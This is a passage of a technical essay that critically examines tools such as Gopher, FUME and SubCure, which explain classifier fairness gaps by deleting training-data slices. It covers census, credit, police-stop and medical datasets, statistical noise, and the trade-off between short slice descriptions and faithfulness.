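Here the two systems nearly agree on the top slice, even though they used different models and different ways of estimating the effect of a deletion. This is the best evidence that a slice can reflect more than the method used to find it. The result is also plausible, because a classifier could easily learn from the records of men with degrees that men earn more. But it could learn this just as well from accurate records of well-paid men as from faulty ones.

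FairDebugger's lists for equalized odds and predictive parity are different again. For equalized odds, four of the top five slices contain executives, and deleting married executives (7.9% support) removes 95.9% of the gap and raises accuracy by 2%. For predictive parity, deleting the best slice, women with a bachelor's degree, removes only 2.3% of the gap.

Pradhan and colleagues identify a real flaw in this dataset, the use of household income for married people. If they are right, many husbands' recorded incomes include their wives' earnings.

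Dataset documentation gives some independent support for this. Adult's documentation states that its compilers kept only people with an adjusted gross income above $100. This figure comes from US tax returns, and couples who file jointly report a single figure. The documentation of a related census dataset also implies that Adult's income label is based on adjusted gross income, because it warns that its own label uses total personal income instead.

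The slices that Slice Finder returned for these data also fit this, with 12,463 husbands and only 1,406 wives. A survey of the population should include about as many wives as husbands, and differences in employment can't explain a ratio of nearly nine to one. If the survey attached a couple's joint income to the husband's record, the income filter would have removed most of the wives. This is an inference from the counts, but it seems more likely than not.

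Yet neither system reported married people, the slice that best matches this flaw, and no slice in the table includes the condition "married". In their introduction, Pradhan and colleagues give the example of husbands who work less than 40 hours a week for the federal government, but their results include no such slice. FairDebugger could not have reported married people as a whole, because they make up about 47% of the data and it limited slices to 15%. Gopher had no such limit, and by its own formula married people should have come first, with a score of about 2.1.

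### Does underestimated influence explain the ranking?

Gopher's estimates for this neural network were far too low, but that alone can't explain the order. The estimate for married people must have been much worse than the others. If the estimate for the third slice was half that slice's true value, for example, the estimate for married people must have been less than a fifth of their true value to rank below it.

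That is quite possible. Pradhan and colleagues note that even second-order estimates can be relatively poor for large parts of the training data, and 47% is a very large part. Gopher also assumes that the gap changes linearly with the model's parameters, which is least reliable when the parameters change a lot. Calculated from the retrained models, the slice Gopher ranked first scores 1.5 and the one it ranked second scores 1.8, which is further evidence that its estimates were more wrong for some slices than for others.

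But this may not be the whole explanation. To test the effect of editing records, Pradhan and colleagues list three other top slices for the census data:

| Slice | Support | Gap removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorced, separated or widowed, age at least 45 | 9.1% | 13.3% | 1.5 |
| Female, never married, not a husband or wife | 14.3% | 19.1% | 1.3 |
| Female, bachelor's degree, husband or wife | 7.6% | 9.1% | 1.2 |

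They don't state which model produced this list, but logistic regression was their default. If they used it here, married people are missing even though the estimates should have been better. Married people could also be missing because deleting them slightly reverses the gap, which would disqualify them as a root cause under Gopher's definition. Publishing the estimated scores alongside the true ones would settle the question.

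Even if Gopher had ranked married people first, this would not have confirmed the flaw. Removing them would leave data in which fewer than one in ten people earn more than $50,000. A classifier trained on that data would predict a high income for almost nobody, man or woman, so the gap between them would shrink even if every income in the dataset were correct.

The last slice in this table also shows how much data preparation can matter. Pradhan and colleagues report that married women with a bachelor's degree make up 7.6% of the records, while Surve and Pradhan report that all women with a bachelor's degree make up 5.0%. Adding a condition can't enlarge a slice, so either the first description contains a misprint or the two teams grouped education levels differently.

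Binning causes a similar problem with the word "middle-aged", which appears in two of the forest's five slices, because the tables don't say which ages it covers. Nobody can find a bank's "high" credit amounts without knowing where "high" begins, either. These descriptions are short and easy to read, but only the person who chose the bins knows which records they cover.

The $50,000 threshold is also a kind of binning. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt, Miller and Schmidt note that it was about the 76th percentile of income in the dataset overall but the 89th among women. They show that the choice of threshold strongly affects both the size of the fairness gap and how methods for reducing it compare. So a slice that accounts for much of the gap at $50,000 might account for much less at $30,000, even though everyone's income is the same. They created new datasets from a more recent survey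 to replace Adult, and FUME's fourth dataset is a version of one of these.

### Police stops in New York

The third dataset covers about 72,500 people whom New York police stopped and questioned. The classifier predicts whether the officer also frisked them, and the gap is between racial groups.

| System and model | Slice | Support | Gap removed | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, logistic regression | Black, no match to a description, outdoors, under 25 | 16.9% | 25.6% | – |
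| | Black, no match to a description, outdoors, aged 25 to 45 | 13.0% | 13.7% | – |
| | White, casing a victim, no violent crime, not near a crime scene | 7.0% | 8.2% | – |
| FairDebugger, random forest | Female | 6.5% | 100% | −1.8% |
| | Light weight, not casing a victim | 6.4% | 40.0% | −0.6% |
| | Heavy build, no match to a description | 6.9% | 36.0% | 0 |
| | Not acting as a lookout, apparent drug deal | 6.0% | 33.8% | +0.2% |
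| | Light weight | 7.8% | 31.2% | −1.2% |

Gopher's slices are the most convincing in any of these experiments. They consist of Black people whom officers frisked and white people they didn't frisk. The top two describe young and middle-aged Black people who didn't match the description of any suspect, which is where one would expect unjustified frisks. Pradhan and colleagues connect this result to the finding that the police department's practices were unconstitutional.

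However, the records here may be accurate. If an officer frisked a man because he was Black, the entry "frisked" correctly records an unjust act, and an auditor looking for data errors would not find one there. Pradhan and colleagues also call the third slice "a clear case of discrimination", because officers did not frisk white people who seemed to be casing a victim. To support that claim, they would need to show that officers did frisk Black people in the same situation.

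The forest's top slice is much harder to interpret. Deleting all women removes 100% of the gap between racial groups, and Surve and Pradhan report the same 100% for statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. These three results can't all be right if the forest is any good. In this dataset, 38.3% of the privileged group and 30.2% of the protected group have the favourable label. Write b for this share in a group, t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate. The share of the group that gets the favourable prediction is

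f + b(t − f)

If equalized odds holds exactly, t and f are the same for both groups, and the shares differ by 0.082 × (t − f). Statistical parity then also requires t to equal f, which makes the predictions unrelated to the truth. In that case, 38.3% of the favourable predictions would be right in one group and 30.2% in the other, a predictive parity gap of 8 points. Averaging the two halves of equalized odds, so that they can cancel, doesn't remove the conflict unless the forest predicts worse than chance.

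At least one of the three figures is probably wrong. A forest that never made a favourable prediction might score zero on all three, but Surve and Pradhan report that several features became more important after the deletion, so the forest was still using them to tell people apart.

Surve and Pradhan explain the slice by a correlation between sex and race, and note that the importance of being male fell by 100% when they deleted the women's records. This was bound to happen, because a forest trained only on men can't use sex to make decisions. The result doesn't suggest that anything is wrong with those records, and few people would want to make a model of police behaviour fairer by leaving out every woman.

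Surve and Pradhan's summary of the dataset may also have the groups swapped. It puts 36% of the people in the protected group. To create a baseline for FUME, they deleted everyone in the protected group with an unfavourable label, and they report that this removed 44.8% of the data. It should have removed about 25% if the protected group is 36% of the data, or 44.7% if it is 64%.

### Newer data and the effect of size

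FUME's fourth dataset covers about 140,000 Californians from the American Community Survey, and the classifier again predicts whether they earn more than $50,000. The fifth covers 11,081 people from a survey of medical spending, and the classifier predicts who will use a lot of medical care.

| Dataset | Slice | Support | Gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California incomes (men and women) | Works overtime, private sector | 14.7% | 27.3% |
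| | Senior | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| | Middle-aged, some college but no degree | 9.6% | 15.0% |
| | Works part-time | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| | Local government | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Medical care (racial groups) | Cancer diagnosis, no chronic bronchitis | 5.9% | 80.8% |
| | Insured, unemployed | 10.7% | 76.0% |
| | Cancer diagnosis, no emphysema | 5.8% | 74.3% |
| | Cancer diagnosis, no cognitive limitations | 5.4% | 72.9% |
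| | Cancer diagnosis | 6.2% | 71.5% |

On the California data, deleting any one small slice removes little of the gap, but Surve and Pradhan found some slices with more than 30% support that removed around 70% of it. They also report that deleting the small slices reduced the importance of race by 53% on average but that of sex by only 6%. Since the gap here is between men and women, the drop in the importance of race doesn't explain much.

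People with cancer need a lot of care, which is a reason to think the records in the medical slices are correct. Surve and Pradhan looked at the people in these slices and write that high spending was "invariably related to the protected group". If so, deleting these slices should have made the forest less likely to predict high use for that group. The protected group already has the lower rate of high use, 12% against 25%, so the gap should have widened. Perhaps they meant the privileged group. They suggest poor data collection or discrimination as possible causes but don't present evidence for either.

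A pattern appears when the five datasets are arranged by size:

| Dataset | Records | Gap removed by each of the top five slices |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 90% to 98% |
| Medical care | 11,081 | 71% to 81% |
| Census income | 45,222 | 34% to 52% |
| Police stops | 72,546 | 31% to 40%, and 100% for women |
| California incomes | 139,833 | 12% to 27% |

Apart from the doubtful result for women, the reductions get smaller as the datasets get larger. Surve and Pradhan argue that a small fraction of a large dataset is unlikely to account for much of the bias. But 5% of the records is the same fraction in a dataset of any size, so it isn't obvious why size should matter. Chance is a simpler explanation, because results are noisier on small datasets and the search picks the largest reductions. If the reductions mainly reflected flaws in the data, there would be no reason for them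 to shrink as the datasets grow, though with five datasets this pattern could also be a coincidence.

### A weak baseline and a missing test

To show that FUME's slices are special, Surve and Pradhan compare them with the baseline just mentioned.

| Dataset | Data removed by the baseline | Share implied by the group sizes | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 14.8% | 14.8% | Falls by 85.5% |
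| Census income | 40.3% | 28.8% | Falls by 74.4%, with accuracy down almost 15% |
| Police stops | 44.8% | 25.1% | Grows eightfold in the other direction |
| Medical care | 55.8% | 56.2% | Falls by 72.2% |

FUME does better on German Credit, and for medical care it achieves a similar or larger reduction with about a tenth of the deletions. On the census data the baseline removes more of the gap, but at a much higher cost. Deleting any of FUME's slices with 5% to 15% support reduced accuracy by 4% at most. (Swapping the groups explains the mismatch for police stops, but not the one for the census data.)

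But this baseline is easy to beat. After the deletion, every remaining member of the protected group has a favourable label, so the forest learns to associate the group with good outcomes and, unsurprisingly, overshoots on the police data. A fairer comparison would be to delete random sets of records of the same size as FUME's slices and retrain the forest each time. If some of the random deletions also removed 90% of the gap on German Credit, Anne would learn very little from the descriptions of FUME's slices.

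Synthetic data would allow a more direct test. A researcher could take a clean dataset, give wrong labels to the younger borrowers in one slice, and check whether FUME lists that slice near the top. Surve and Pradhan created synthetic datasets with up to 500,000 records and 30 features, but used them only to measure how long FUME takes to run.

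## How much faithfulness is given up for a short description?

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the model's behaviour. Anne can check this by deleting the records it names and retraining. But the 50 borrowers whose records add most to the gap may not fit any short description, in which case FUME or Gopher can only report a slice that accounts for less of it.

### Three separate losses

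Suppose Anne is willing to delete at most k records. Four values of R matter here, all based on the absolute sizes of the gaps, so that 1 is the maximum:

- A is the highest R she could get by deleting any k records or fewer.
- B is the highest R she could get by deleting a slice that fits a permitted description and has at most k records.
- C is the R of the slice that the program reports, after retraining.
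- E is the program's estimate of C.

With k = 50, A, B, C and E might be 0.98, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.62. Requiring a short description lowers faithfulness by A − B, or 0.23. The search lowers it by another B − C, or 0.20, because it missed a better slice. The estimate is too high by E − C, or 0.07. Only A − B is faithfulness given up for interpretability, since a more thorough search and better estimates would shrink the other two gaps without lengthening the descriptions.

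Anne can measure E − C by retraining once. For B − C, she could retrain for every permitted slice. German Credit has at most 54,809 slices with up to three conditions, so this would take about three hours if each retraining took a fifth of a second. (Part of B − C may come from bad estimates that put the slices in the wrong order. She could isolate that part by repeating the program's own search with retraining in place of the estimates.)

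A is much harder to find, because 1,000 records contain about 10⁸⁵ different sets of 50. But Anne doesn't need the best set to get a lower bound on the faithfulness given up. If any free set of 50 is more faithful than the best described slice, requiring a description gives up at least the difference.

The published results also put an upper limit on how much faithfulness is given up. A can't exceed 1, so A − B can't exceed 1 − C. FUME's top slice for German Credit removes 97.8% of the gap, so if that figure is right, a free set of the same size could remove at most 2.2 percentage points more. On the California incomes, the top slice removes only 27.3%, so a free set could remove up to 73 points more.

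### Free deletion against described deletion

Neither the Gopher paper nor the FUME paper compares its slices with the best sets of records that could be found without requiring a description. The closest direct evidence is about causal estimates and comes from Gabbay and colleagues, who ran SubCure in two modes with the same targets. One mode deletes whichever records help most and recalculates the influence of the remaining records after every ten deletions. The other can delete only a slice defined by a conjunction of conditions.

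| Estimated effect | Free deletion | Described slice | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being the heavier twin, on death in the first year | 270 records (1.1%), moves the estimate 94.4% of the way to zero | 4,401 records (18.3%), moves it 101.8% | 16 |
| Not having a disability, on wages | 8,400 records (0.7%), raises it 31.1% | 141,168 records (11.9%), raises it 35.3% | 17 |
| Higher education, on software developers' salaries | 67 records (0.14%), lowers it 37.5% | 3,744 records (7.8%), lowers it 37.6% | 56 |
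| Home ownership, on credit risk (German Credit) | 42 records (4.2%), lowers it 95.4% | None found below 20% of the data | – |

The described slices are 16 to 56 times as large as the sets removed by free deletion. The gap is even wider for lowering the wage estimate by about a third. Free deletion needed 7,200 records, while the described slice had 889,626, about three quarters of the data. Gabbay and colleagues describe the people in that slice as having Medicare and no disability. That is hard to believe, because Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The Medicare code may have been reversed.

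The two modes can also suggest different explanations, so the described slice isn't always just a rougher version of the free set. Many of the 270 twins in the free set seem to have been born extremely early. The described slice consists of first-born twins who weighed between 1,786 and 1,999 grams. The first result would lead an investigator to look at extreme prematurity, and the second would lead them to look at birth order and weight.

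### Why the ratios are not an exact price

Both modes use heuristics, so either may delete more records than necessary. Free deletion did so for the twins. ZamInfluence, Broderick, Giordano and Meager's program for the method in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), reached the target by deleting only 180 records, which raises the ratio from 16 to 24. The described slice may also be larger than necessary, because SubCure stops at the first slice that reaches the target.

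For the free deletion on wages, SubCure saved time by choosing records from a 10% sample, then also deleting each chosen record's 100 nearest neighbours in the full data. The reported totals for this dataset (7,200, 8,400 and 9,600) are all multiples of 100, as expected from this procedure. Choosing every record individually would probably have taken fewer deletions, so the figure of 17 is likely too low.

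The two deletions also have slightly different effects. For the twins, one stops short of zero and the other goes past it. The developers' salaries give the cleanest comparison because the two changes are almost identical.

More importantly, these are causal estimates, mostly from linear regression, and a classifier's fairness gap may behave differently. Deleting 67 extreme salaries can change an average a lot, but a credit label is either 0 or 1, so no single borrower's label can be that extreme.

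Some faithfulness is also lost because SubCure's descriptions can't mention the outcome, rather than because they are short. Its free mode can pick records because of their outcomes. The twins data contain 11,984 lighter twins, and the effect of −0.016 corresponds to about 190 more deaths among them than among the heavier twins. Ignoring the adjustment for other variables, deleting about 180 lighter twins who died would bring the effect to −0.001, the edge of the target range. ZamInfluence also needed about 180 deletions. A described slice can remove those deaths only by removing thousands of survivors as well.

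### Measuring the price exactly

For some regressions, researchers could now calculate the cost of a description exactly. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, show how to find the best free set of a given size when one coefficient is of interest. They first subtract from the treatment and the outcome whatever the other variables predict. If x is what remains of a record's treatment and r is its error in the regression on these remainders, then deleting a set S lowers the coefficient by

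(sum of x·r over S) / (sum of x² over the records left)

The numerator measures how much the deleted records were raising the coefficient, and the denominator measures how much information remains to estimate it. A record with an extreme x can affect both, so ranking records by their individual effects can fail. In one example with five points, the most influential single point isn't among the best three to delete.

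The method starts with a guess η for the best achievable value of this ratio. It scores each record by x·r + η·x², selects the k records with the highest scores, and uses that set's ratio as the new η. It repeats these steps until the set stops changing, and the final set has the best achievable ratio. This typically takes three rounds and, when choosing 100,000 records from a million, less than a fifth of a second.

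A researcher could check every short conjunction of the same size as this set and compare the best one with it. The difference would be A − B for that regression. Konrad and Kuschnig suggest a related extension in which the selection must respect some structure, such as clusters or blocks of time. Their method doesn't apply directly to fairness gaps, because a classifier's gap doesn't have this simple form.

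Their results also weaken the case for treating the best free set as the true explanation. In seven trials of microcredit, a greedy search that deleted one record at a time usually came close to the largest possible effect, but often by deleting different records from those in the best set. In the Mongolia trial, one early choice left the search far short of that effect. If several quite different sets have nearly the same effect, calling any one of them the responsible records is too strong a claim.

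### What would richer descriptions recover?

SubCure already allows longer conjunctions, but its five-condition slice of developers is still 56 times as large as the free set. A long conjunction can single out one person or a small group of similar people, but not 42 people who have little in common. In practice, minimum support also limits the number of conditions. If each condition halves the slice, four conditions leave about 62 of the 1,000 borrowers in German Credit, and a fifth takes the slice below 5%.

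Allowing "or" would help with scattered records, but Gabbay and colleagues leave this to future work. Even one "or" between two conjunctions of up to three conditions raises the number of candidates from 54,809 to about 1.5 billion. The reader then has to remember up to six conditions and faces the harder question of whether the two groups share a cause or the program joined them only because their effects add up.

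Finer bins would let a slice match the problem region more closely, but readers look for meaning in the boundaries. Gabbay and colleagues note that the twins' weight band ends just below 2 kg, which they call the clinical threshold for low birth weight. The usual threshold is 2.5 kg. This benchmark only includes twins under 2 kg, so the band is probably just the heaviest group in the data.

Conditions on the label are the most attractive addition to the descriptions. Pradhan and colleagues and Surve and Pradhan allow only conditions on features. Gopher's top slices for German Credit are mostly older good risks. Adding "and a good risk" would exclude the few bad risks, whose records probably help to narrow the gap, and the description would be almost as easy to read.

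But deletion by label can work just as well when every label is correct. In Surve and Pradhan's version of German Credit, 411 of the 1,000 people are in the younger group, and about 263 of them are good risks. Deleting 56 of the 148 younger bad risks would raise the younger group's share of good risks from 64% to 74%, the same as the older group's. We can always find such a set when the groups' labels differ this much, so Anne couldn't learn from it whether the bank had made mistakes. It seems better to keep the label out of the search and then show her how many good and bad risks from each age group the slice contains.

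This precaution has a drawback when someone has tampered with the labels. The poisoning test by Pradhan and colleagues used anchoring attacks, which place false records close to a genuine record but give them the opposite label. The false records have ordinary features, so any conjunction of features that covers them also covers genuine records nearby.

The two clusters that held almost 70% of the poisoned records needed no description, but Pradhan and colleagues don't report how large they were. That share would be impressive if the clusters made up 10% of the data, but not if they made up 60%. Still, the test shows that harmful records can be close together even when no one has a short description for them.

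### Is the best free set a fair standard?

A described slice has so far looked like a poor substitute for the best freely chosen set, but part of the difference may come from overfitting in the freely chosen set. Someone who can delete any records can nearly always find a set whose deletion gives the result they want, even in perfect data. This is harder when the set must be describable in a restricted language.

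Broderick and colleagues study how much an estimate can change if someone deletes the small share of the data that affects it most. They give each record an influence score, delete the records with the most extreme scores in one direction, and rerun the analysis once to check. The largest possible change is at least as big as the one they measure in the rerun.

One of their examples is a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on household profit was −$4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. Deleting one household changed the estimate to +$0.40. Deleting 15 changed it to +$7.03 with a standard error of $2.55, which is statistically significant and has the opposite sign.

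This doesn't require outliers or a badly chosen model. To a first approximation, deleting a share α of the data can overturn a conclusion if

signal / noise ≤ shape

The signal is how far the estimate has to move. The noise is roughly the estimate's standard error times √N, where N is the number of records. The shape depends on the influence of the most extreme records and is at most √(α(1 − α)). As N grows, the standard error shrinks but the noise does not, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem.

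We can use this to compare free and described deletion. Suppose there are 10,000 records, their influence scores follow a bell curve, and Anne deletes 5% of them. The shape is then about 0.103, so the best free set can move the estimate by 0.103 × √10,000, or about ten standard errors. A random 5% typically moves it by √(0.05/0.95), or 0.23 standard errors. If she tried 54,809 slices whose descriptions were unrelated to the effect, the best would move it about four times as much as a typical one.

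| Choice of 5% of the records | Movement of the estimate, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| One random set | 0.2 |
| Best of 54,809 irrelevant slices | about 1 |
| Best free set | about 10 |

So if deleting a described slice moves an estimate by five standard errors, chance is a poor explanation. Deleting a freely chosen set could move the estimate as far even when nothing is wrong with the data. The calculation applies to a simple estimate, not to a random forest, which adds its own randomness. But it suggests that the effect of deleting a slice with a short description can be better evidence of a pattern than a larger effect from deleting a freely chosen set.

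The protection is weaker for small datasets. In German Credit, the difference in labels between the age groups is only about 3.4 standard errors, so a lucky slice could account for nearly a third of it. The protection also weakens as the language grows, because every extra feature, finer bin or "or" adds candidates. With enough identifying columns, a conjunction can describe any set. An analyst who tries several sets of bins and reports the best one has the same problem, even if the final description is short.

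Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025) prove in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* that ordinary linear regression withstands the deletion of any k records if k is a tiny share of the data, the records are independent and extreme values are rare. This partly answers the more alarming results about data dropping, and it means that when a handful of records overturns a result, the data deserve a closer look. But they also prove that this protection fails when k is a fixed share of the data, as it is for slices with 5% to 15% support, even if the data are clean.

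They then looked at the records that earlier free searches had chosen. In a study of cash transfers in Mexico, many had outcomes 5 or 10 standard deviations above the average, and some more than 20. With a regression method that gives large errors less weight, reversing the result took roughly two to six times as many deletions. (Broderick and colleagues had found that trimming extreme outcomes in this study didn't necessarily make it less sensitive, so outliers may not be the whole explanation.)

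*Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) offers a more formal check by calculating the greatest influence that a small set of data points should have through natural variation alone. An analyst can then test whether the observed influence is excessive. A similar test for slices would have to account for the number of descriptions searched.

Free deletion can also help show whether a description is suitable. In a dataset that compares night-time lights with countries' reported GDP, Azar and colleagues found that the freely chosen records came from only a few countries and years. The search had found something close to a describable group without being required to. Anne could search for a free set among her borrowers and check whether its members share any features. If they do, a short description probably loses little faithfulness, but if they don't, she should be wary of any slice meant to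 describe them.

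## Does a large reduction show that the slice caused the unfairness?

Surve and Pradhan report that deleting 40 borrowers from German Credit removed 97.8% of the gap between older and younger people. This is weaker evidence against those 40 records than it sounds, because the gap comes from a small number of test applicants, and even a real reduction can come from deleting records that contain no mistakes.

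### How few applicants make up a gap

The published percentages fit a test set of 200 people. If its mix of ages matches the whole dataset, 118 of them are older and 82 are younger. The gap is about 10 points, so suppose the forest approves 94 of the older applicants (79.7%) and 57 of the younger ones (69.5%). The standard error of the gap is

√(0.797 × 0.203 / 118 + 0.695 × 0.305 / 82) ≈ 0.063

The gap is therefore 10.2 points, with a standard error of 6.3 and a 95% interval from about −2 to 22. From these 200 people, the bank couldn't be sure that the forest favours older applicants.

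If the forest approves eight more younger applicants, the gap falls to 0.4 points, a reduction of 96%. Rejecting 12 more older applicants also closes it, without approving any more younger ones. FairDebugger's top five slices remove between 89.9% and 97.8% of the gap. The best and fifth differ by about 0.8 points, less than the effect of changing one applicant's prediction, so their order means very little.

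However, the standard error of 6.3 points exaggerates the doubt about the reduction itself. The same 200 people are in the test set before and after the deletion. If the older ones happen to be unusually creditworthy, this raises both gaps and mostly cancels out. Only people whose predictions change affect the difference between the two gaps:

| What happens after the deletion | Change in gap | Standard error |
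|---|---|---|
| 8 younger people gain approval and nobody else changes | −9.8 points | 3.3 |
| 14 younger people gain approval and 6 lose it; 6 older people gain and 6 lose | −9.8 points | 6.1 |
| The bank uses a new test set of 200 people for the second measurement | −9.8 points | 8.6 |

If Anne had picked the slice in advance, the first row would be fairly good evidence that the slice caused the unfairness. The second row would be weak evidence, even though the reduction is the same, so she should count how many predictions change in each direction. Surve and Pradhan report only the net effect on the gap and on accuracy.

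Sampling noise matters much less on larger datasets. If Anne held back a fifth of the census income data, she would have about 6,100 men and 2,900 women to test on. If the model approved 31% of the men and 11% of the women, matching the labels, the gap would be 20 points with a standard error of 0.8 points. That error is too small for sampling noise to explain why deleting men with bachelor's degrees halved the gap.

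### The best of 2,299 slices

If each of eight changed predictions were equally likely to go either way, there would be a 1 in 256 chance that all eight favoured the younger group. But FUME explored 2,299 slices on German Credit and reported the best. If every deletion changed eight younger people's predictions at random, about nine of the deletions would lead to all eight being approved.

More generally, suppose that no slice has a real effect, and that each deletion changes the 10.2-point gap by a random amount that follows a bell curve around zero. Some slices will still bring the gap close to zero:

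| Standard deviation of the random changes | Slices out of 2,299 expected to remove at least 90% of the gap |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 0 |
| 3 points | 2 |
| 4 points | 20 |
| 5 points | 48 |

Nobody has published the standard deviation for German Credit. Anne could estimate it by deleting random sets of borrowers of the same size as the reported slices. Unlearning and retraining are known to disagree by up to 25%, which would be about 2.5 points here if the 25% is a share of the gap. That suggests training randomness alone produces a standard deviation below 2 points. But deleting different borrowers also changes the forest, so the total could be larger.

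Pradhan and colleagues retrain the model without each of their top slices, which corrects errors in the influence estimates but doesn't solve this problem. They measure both the original gap and the new one on the same test set that the search used to choose the slices. A slice that ranked high because of a few unusual applicants in that set will look good on them again.

Anne could fix this by splitting the data into three parts. She would train on the first, search for slices with the second, and use the third only to measure the gap before and after deleting the chosen slice. The measured change would then equal the slice's true effect on average, even if the slice was chosen by luck. But German Credit is too small for this to work well. With 200 people in the third part, the change would still have a standard error of 3 to 6 points. Anne could also repeat the whole analysis with many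 random splits and count how often the same slice is chosen.

Chung and colleagues built safeguards against such luck into Slice Finder. Their significance test, which compares a slice S with the other records S′, is Welch's t-test:

t = (μ_S − μ_S′) / √(σ²_S/|S| + σ²_S′/|S′|)

Here μ is the average loss and σ² is its variance between records. Since a trivial difference can be significant in a large dataset, they also require a minimum effect size:

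φ = √2 × (μ_S − μ_S′) / √(σ²_S + σ²_S′)

An effect size of 1 means that the averages are one standard deviation apart.

Slice Finder then limits the false alarms across all its tests. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to do this, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Chung and colleagues prefer α-investing because it works when nobody knows in advance how many tests there will be. It keeps the expected number of false discoveries below a chosen fraction of the expected number of discoveries. Their version risks its entire allowance on each test, on the theory that the largest slices come first and are the most likely to be real. On census data, it was slightly more accurate than Bonferroni and another standard correction. (They also write that Bonferroni is conservative and has a high false discovery rate, which is hard to reconcile.)

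A Bonferroni correction would be too strict for FUME's search of German Credit. With 2,299 tests, each would need a p-value below about 0.00002. In a simple test of whether changed predictions favour one group, at least 17 predictions would have to change, all in favour of younger people. Closing the gap takes only 8 to 12 such changes, so a slice could not pass the test just by closing the gap, even if its effect were real. If Anne instead named ten slices before looking at the results, nine changes in the same direction would be enough. On a small dataset, she would probably learn more by testing a few slices she already had good reason to suspect than by searching thousands.

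### Training the same model again

Fairness gaps can also change when the data stay the same. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small neural network 50 times to predict income from a newer census survey, using the same training and test records each time. They measured the gap between men and women by average odds, the mean of the differences in true and false positive rates. The gap varied widely between runs, even with methods designed to make the model fairer, while the network's overall performance varied much less.

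Ganesh and colleagues then looked for the source of the randomness. Training starts from random weights and makes many passes through the data, called epochs, each in a newly shuffled order. The gap hardly varied when they changed only the starting weights. When they changed only the shuffles, it varied about as much as when both were random. They trace this to under-represented groups, for whom the network's predictions are less certain and so more easily changed by the last few records it learned from.

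Deleting a slice usually changes the order of the remaining training records, even with the same random seed. Shuffling 950 records generally won't give the order of the original 1,000 with 50 missing. A network retrained without a slice has therefore learned from different data in a different order, and either difference could have changed the gap. In Gopher's census experiment, which used a neural network, deleting slices reduced the gap by only 6% to 12%, so reshuffling could explain part of the reduction. Reshuffling is less of a concern for its German Credit results because they came from logistic regression, which normally has a single best set of weights that full training reaches in any order.

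Ganesh and colleagues could make a network fairer within one epoch by choosing the order of its training data, without deleting any records and with little effect on overall performance. The improvement was competitive with existing methods for reducing unfairness. They warn that an attacker could use the same method to control the gap.

Other researchers have found similar instability. According to Ganesh and colleagues' review, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of the language model BERT with different random seeds and found that fairness varied significantly between them. Amir and colleagues tested methods for reducing bias in models of clinical text and found no statistically significant improvement after accounting for training randomness. Friedler and colleagues found that measured fairness also varied notably with how the data was split into training and test sets.

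Averaging over several training runs reduces this noise, as it does for forests. If the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, and Anne trains k models with the slice and k without it, the noise in the comparison is

s × √(2/k)

For s = 2 points, this is 2.8 points with one model on each side and 0.9 with ten. Training more models doesn't reduce the sampling noise from using the same 200 test applicants. Anne needs more test applicants for that. For neural networks, Ganesh and colleagues suggest estimating s from the variation between epochs in a single run, which is close to the variation between runs and requires less training. Random forests don't have epochs, so Anne would have to train several.

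### What deletion does establish

If the reduction persists on new applicants and across repeated training runs, Anne has good evidence for the causal claim that the gap would have been smaller if the bank had trained its model without these borrowers. She chose which records to delete and kept everything else the same, so no hidden factor can explain the difference. Pradhan and colleagues are therefore justified in calling this claim "causal".

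But they also call such a slice a "root cause", which suggests much more. Their definition covers any slice whose deletion shrinks the gap without reversing it, even if the gap falls only from 0.200 to 0.199. If deletions widened the gap as often as they narrowed it, nearly half of all slices would count as root causes. In ordinary use, a root cause is the mistake or practice that led to the problem, and deleting records can't identify that.

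Suppose a bank has records of 200 older and 200 younger borrowers, and 140 in each group are good risks. Its clerks wrongly mark 30 of the good younger borrowers, all renters, as bad risks. The labels then show 140 good risks among the older borrowers and 110 among the younger ones. Suppose also that the classifier approves each group at the rate of good risks in that group's training labels, so the gap in approval rates is 70% − 55% = 15 points.

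Anne tries deleting three slices of 40 people each, with nobody in more than one:

| Deleted slice | Labels in the slice | Wrong labels | New gap | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger renters | 5 good, 35 bad | 30 | 4.4 points | 0.71 |
| Younger and unemployed | 2 good, 38 bad | 0 | 2.5 points | 0.83 |
| Older homeowners | 40 good | 0 | 7.5 points | 0.50 |

The slice with all the errors ranks second, behind a slice whose labels are all correct. Deleting the older homeowners also removes half of the gap, because the deletion compensates for errors about other people. Better estimates or more test data would not change this ranking.

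A search for slices that shrink the gap also misses errors that hide unfairness. If the clerks had wrongly marked some younger bad risks as good, those errors would have narrowed the gap. Deleting the slice that contains them would widen it, so the slice would have a negative R and never appear in the results.

The three values of R in the table add up to 2.04, so they can't be shares of the unfairness. The reductions for the five German Credit slices add up to 468%, although the slices contain at most 39% of the training records. One possible reason is that the gap depends on a few borderline applicants, and many different changes to the training data could get them approved. Anne could check whether the same test applicants gain approval each time. If they do, she should look at why those applicants are borderline before investigating five separate groups of borrowers.

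Anne could also test whether a slice's description matters. FairDebugger's top slice contains people with a certain checking account status and many dependants. She could instead delete other borrowers at random, with the same numbers of good and bad risks from each age group as the slice. If the gap falls just as much, then checking accounts and dependants probably have nothing to do with the reduction. In the bank example, deleting any 38 bad risks and 2 good ones from the younger group would have the same effect as deleting the unemployed slice.

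### Data that nobody collected

Pradhan and colleagues hope that explanations like Gopher's will reveal many kinds of problem in the training data, including imbalance, missing data and selection bias. Surve and Pradhan suggest that Anne might discover a group with too few records and collect more. But deleting existing records doesn't test the effect of missing ones. Gopher and FairDebugger also ignore slices below a minimum support, usually 5% of the data. If the bank has records of only 20 young self-employed women among 1,000 borrowers, neither system can report them as a slice at that minimum.

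*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) gives a better way to think about this. It splits a model's expected error on a group into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias + variance

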